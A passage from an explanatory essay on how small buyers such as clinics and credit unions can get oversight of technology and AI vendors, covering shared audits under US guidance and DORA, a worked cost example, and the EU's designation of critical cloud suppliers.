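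Small buyers can reasonably object that they can't use this model. A large bank has a department for vendor risk, and technology companies offer special contract terms to financial customers because supervisors expect them. A small clinic has neither the staff nor a supervisor whose demands the vendor takes seriously, so the vendor can refuse it an audit with little consequence. Some regulated lenders also have this problem. In May 2025 the US Government Accountability Office pointed out that the regulator of credit unions lacks the authority to examine their technology vendors.

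Both systems make some allowance for size. The US guidance lets banks scale their checks to the risk and share the work, and DORA allows firms to pool their audits. In the worked example, if four companies buying the same scores could share one $3,000 check, each would pay $750 to avoid an expected loss of $1,000. The check would then be worthwhile even though the vendor had no reason to do its own. This works only if one check is valid for all four companies, which is more plausible for a common product than for one that each customer configures differently. Clinics would also need someone to organize the sharing, perhaps a trade association.

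Direct oversight of suppliers could help small buyers more, because it doesn't depend on what any customer can negotiate. In November 2025 the EU authorities designated the first 19 critical suppliers under DORA. The list included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is developing AI models. A small bank that uses a model through Microsoft's cloud therefore benefits from supervision it couldn't have arranged itself, but that supervision is mainly about whether services are secure and available, and much less about whether a model's answers are right.
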